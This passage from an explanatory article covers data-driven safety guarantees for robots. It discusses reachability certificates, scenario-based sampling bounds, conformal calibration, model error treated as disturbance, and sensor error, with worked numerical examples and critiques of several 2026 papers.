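How loose this is depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose the robot needs ten successful moves, each with probability 0.1. If a failed move leaves it where it is, it needs 100 steps on average, a billion times fewer than the bound. If a failed move sends it back to the start, it needs ten successes in a row, which takes

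(1/p_min¹⁰ − 1)/(1 − p_min) ≈ 11 billion steps

on average. Both robots have the same D and p_min, so no bound that uses only these two numbers can be below 11 billion. A much better bound requires knowing where failures lead.

Proving arrival with probability one takes far less data than estimating the arrival time. In a system with finitely many states, it is enough to have seen a path to the goal from every state. An engineer who can start trials anywhere needs about 66 samples from each of the robot's ten states, or 660 in total, to have a 99 percent chance of seeing all ten successful moves. Those paths and p_min also give a ranking supermartingale. For a state d steps from the goal, take

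V = 1/p_minᴰ + 1/p_minᴰ⁻¹ + …, with d terms.

This V falls by at least 1 on average even if every failure leads to the worst state.

### Moving a certificate from the learned model to the real system

Akshay and colleagues instead build their certificate by estimating every transition probability and computing the expected hitting time V in the estimated model, where V falls by exactly 1 per step on average. Let η be the sum of all errors in the estimated probabilities and B the largest value of V. The errors can change the expected next value of V by at most Bη, so in the real system V still falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average. The certificate is therefore valid if η is less than 1/B.

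When B can be huge, this requires extreme accuracy. For D = 10 and p_min = 0.1, the paper's theorem needs a total error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which would take more than 10²⁷ samples. The paper leaves open whether the number of samples must grow exponentially with D. The 660-sample certificate suggests that it need not, at least when trials can start in any state.

The experiments changed the probabilities of seven small processes slightly and checked whether V was still a certificate.

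| Process | B | η | Fall guaranteed by 1 − Bη | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, forward probabilities 0.01 | 200 | 0.0167 | None | 0.50 |
| Cycle with one rare move | 82.5 | 0.02 | None | 0.78 |
| Cycle, forward probabilities 0.1 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Process without cycles | 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Chain of six states | 15.7 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
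| 100 states with one rare move | 10,667 | 0.01 | None | 0.96 |

The certificate stayed valid in all seven cases, although the theorem covers only four. Akshay and colleagues conclude that their condition is conservative, but they tried only one change per process. In the first process, V is 150 next to the goal and 200 at the farthest state. In the state next to the goal, moving a probability of 0.006 from the goal to the farthest state would raise the expected next value of V by 1.2. This is more than V's expected fall of 1 there, so the change would break the certificate, even though its total error of 0.012 is smaller than the one in the experiment.

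### Guarantees over sampled starts

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so engineers cannot test them all. In the *scenario approach*, they draw starting states at random from a candidate set, simulate a run from each and count the failures. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains the two numbers in the resulting guarantee. The *violation level* is an upper limit on the probability that a new random start fails. The *confidence* is the probability that the sample was representative enough for this limit to hold. For example, if all 688 simulated runs succeed, engineers can say with 99.9 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of starts fail, provided they fixed the set before sampling.

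*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) applies this to a wheeled robot that must be able to retreat to a safe disc of radius 2 metres within eight seconds. A neural network takes a map of obstacles and outputs an approximate value function like the one for the drifting vessel. To allow for errors, the method accepts only states where the function is below some negative level, rather than just below zero.

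The study tested 41 levels, each on 15,000 random pairs of a map and a start. It aimed for a violation level of 0.5 percent and allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a misleading result. Any of the 41 levels could pass by luck, so the method divides that one-in-a-million chance by 41. A level then passes if it has at most 32 failures. Twenty-two levels passed, and the method kept the one with the largest set.

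The disturbance is adversarial, although the starts are random. The simulations contain no disturbance but require extra clearance from obstacles and from the edge of the disc. If the velocity disturbance is at most a and the turning disturbance at most b, a robot with a top speed of v that repeats the same commands can be off course after t seconds by at most

r(t) = at + ½vbt².

With the study's values (a = 0.028 m/s, b = 0.01 radians per second and v = 1 m/s), r is 0.55 metres after eight seconds. A run that passes with this clearance succeeds against every allowed disturbance.

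In a further test on 4,000 new maps with random disturbances, the robot failed twice, both times by arriving late. At the same confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.48 percent.

A failure rate of 0.5 percent over random starts is an average, and some starts may fail far more often. Every start could fail on one map in 200, or the starts in one small region could fail on every map. A robot that leaves the same charging station every morning may fail every day if the station is in such a region. Taking more samples lowers the provable failure rate but never proves that no such region exists.

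The states from which a robot starts in use may also differ from those in the sample. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) state that their bounds apply to the distribution they sampled from, not to the states that occur in flight. They simulate a drone with 12 state variables overtaking an opponent before a gate, and use 158 samples for a violation level of 10 percent at 99.9 percent confidence. A learned controller flies the drone while it is in a certified region, and a planner takes over elsewhere. The planner was active in 38 percent of the 1,423 control steps they timed, and no certificate applied in those steps.

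The certificate also relies on too few samples. Each sample is a pair of nearby starts, used to bound how far the two trajectories separate. With 158 pairs, the 10 percent level holds for any single time step, but the proof needs the bound to hold at all 30 steps together. By the same sample-size formula, that would take about 740 pairs.

### Calibrating a model's errors

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose an engineer compares 99 predicted trajectories with what the robot did and ranks them by their largest error. If the next trial comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 95 percent probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 earlier errors, whatever the distribution of the errors.

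That probability averages over possible calibration trials as well as new ones. For a particular set of 99 trials, the true coverage typically differs from 95 percent by about two percentage points. To be 99.9 percent confident that the coverage is at least 95 percent, an engineer needs at least 135 trials, and with exactly 135 has to use the largest error. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses this stricter kind of calibration to enclose a system's reachable states.

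The guarantee depends on whether the calibration covers a whole trajectory or each step separately. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) bounds the gap between the planned and actual trajectory over randomly drawn planning problems. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) calibrates an interval for each time step and then computes the reachable states within those intervals. If each step has a 1 percent chance of falling outside its interval, the chance that at least one of 50 steps does so can be as high as 50 percent.

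*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) stresses that a set that contains most trajectories can also be very different from the full reachable set. If a robot turns left in 97 percent of runs and right in 3 percent, a set that covers only the left turns can have 95 percent coverage, even if the right turns lead off a cliff.

### Model error as an added disturbance

A learned model's errors can count as extra disturbance, as a network's errors did in the line example. If D is the bound on the disturbance and E is the largest error in the predicted next state, the worst-case methods apply with a disturbance bound of D + E. In the line example with D = 0.6, the guarantee no longer holds once E reaches 0.4.

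The model may be less accurate between the samples, so the measured errors alone do not give E. A Lipschitz constant for the error can bound it between samples, much as a Lipschitz constant covered the gaps in the pendulum's grid check. If the error is at most 0.05 at every sample, no point is more than 0.1 from a sample, and the constant is 2, then E is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.25. Like p_min, the constant is an assumption that rules out behaviour the samples could miss, and more data can refute it but not prove it.

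The disturbance bound D may also come from data. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a deliberately large set of possible disturbances for a linear system and shrinks it to fit the disturbances inferred from measurements. A later disturbance may still fall outside the smaller set. For a disturbance with two components, the paper's formula requires about 11,200 samples to show with 99.9 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of disturbances will do so. The formula assumes the samples are independent, but the method infers them jointly from one trajectory.

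The guarantee also weakens as the prediction gets longer. If the model set and each step's disturbance set each fail with probability at most δ, the enclosure holds for k steps with probability at least 1 − (k + 1)δ. With δ = 0.001, this bound is about 98 percent for 20 steps and 90 percent for 100, and it falls to zero at 999 steps.

### A quadrotor and a pushed object

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses enclosures of learned models while a robot is moving. In one task a robot pushes a T-shaped object to a goal around an unsafe region, and in the other a quadrotor flies around a spherical obstacle. Networks trained on simulated data predict the motion. Training penalised large enclosures as well as prediction errors, which made the enclosures much tighter and the predictions slightly less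 accurate.

At each planning step, the software draws a box around the estimated state and propagates the box through the network, much as the competition tools did for the car. It compares many action sequences and penalises those whose boxes overlap forbidden areas.

The disturbance bounds were 0.05 in planning and 0.015 in low-level control for the pushing task, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the quadrotor. The paper gives no units. Planning worked about equally well with and without enclosures when disturbances were small, but succeeded more often with enclosures when disturbances were large. An ordinary planner with an ordinary model did much worse under large disturbances, especially on the quadrotor.

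The hardware evidence is one demonstration of the pushing task on a Kuka robot arm, with the planner running about ten times a second. Shen and Chou call the demonstration qualitative. It shows that the computation is fast enough, but it doesn't provide a success rate or measure how often the real object left the predicted boxes.

The boxes enclose the motion predicted by the learned network, which can differ from the real object's motion. Shen and Chou suggest adding a calibrated error bound to cover the difference. Each box accounts for error in the present state but not for new disturbances later in the plan, which the robot handles by replanning. The planner can still choose a sequence with an unsafe box if other terms in its objective outweigh the penalty. The boxes therefore help the robot reach its goal but do not prove that it will.

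Predicting further ahead was harder than enclosing many variables. For six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables, the software enclosed two seconds of motion in 0.2 seconds, and the position ranges were 1.37 times as wide as those of 100,000 sampled runs. Extending the prediction for the quadrotor's controller fivefold made 42 percent of the enclosures infinitely large. Splitting the starting box into eight pieces reduced this to 24 percent.

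### When the disturbance exceeds its bound

A worst-case proof shows that the system reaches its goal if the disturbance stays within D. When a disturbance exceeds D, the proof no longer applies, and the effect depends on the system.

On the ordinary line with D = 0.6, suppose one push has size 1.6. The push adds one unit to the distance the point must travel. The point can make this up at 0.4 per step, so the worst case from x = 10 rises from 23 steps to 25.

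On the unstable line, a single violation can destroy the guarantee. A point at 1.9 is certain to arrive if every push is at most 0.6. If the first push is 0.8, the next position is

1.2 × 1.9 − 1 + 0.8 = 2.08.

This is beyond the edge at 2, so an opponent can now keep the point out forever without exceeding 0.6 again. With uniform noise, the point would still arrive with probability above 99.9 percent.

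For the retreating robot of Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, doubling both disturbance bounds doubles the possible deviation after eight seconds from 0.55 metres to 1.09. A run that would end 1.4 metres from the centre of the safe disc without disturbance passes the original test, but under the doubled bounds it could end 2.49 metres from the centre, outside the disc. At about 3.7 times the assumed bounds, no run that needs the full eight seconds could pass.

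A robot can check the assumption as it moves. If it measures its state exactly, the difference between the predicted and actual next state is the combined disturbance and model error for that step. A monitor can raise an alarm when this difference exceeds D + E, but only after the violation. In the unstable line example, the point would already be at 2.08 when the alarm was raised.

Guarantees from samples may also fail when conditions change. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) gives guarantees that tolerate perturbed trajectories and a shift in their distribution, up to a limit the engineer has to choose.

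### Errors in sensing

So far the controller has known the true state. Now suppose that, on the ordinary line, the sensor can be wrong by up to s. When the controller tries to move the point to zero, it misses by the sensor error, and the disturbance can push the point up to 0.6 further. The next position can therefore be as far as s + 0.6 from zero, so the point is sure to reach the target |x| ≤ 1 and stay there if s is at most 0.4.

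With s = 0.5, an opponent who controls both errors can hold the point at 1.1 forever. The sensor reads 0.6, the controller pushes by −0.6 and leaves the point at 0.5, and the disturbance pushes it back to 1.1. A stronger motor would not help, because the controller already cancels the whole measured distance. The reading also cannot establish that the point is outside the target, since 0.6 fits any position from 0.1 to 1.1.

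The size of this effect generally depends on how sharply the controller reacts. If a 1-centimetre change in the reading changes the control by up to 10 centimetres, and the control adds directly to the next position, then a 1-centimetre sensor error acts like a disturbance of up to 10 centimetres. If the control jumps at some reading, even a tiny sensor error near that reading can switch the controller to a very different action.

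A robot can reduce uncertainty about its state by combining readings over time. It keeps a set of states consistent with the readings so far, moves that set forward with its model, and removes states that do not fit the next reading. *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data* (2026) learns such sets from recorded inputs and sensor outputs. One of its guarantees bounds the probability that, on a new trajectory, the predicted sets fail to contain a sensor output or grow larger than a learned limit. Proving that the robot has reached its goal requires every state in the set to be inside the target, so the set must be small enough to fit.
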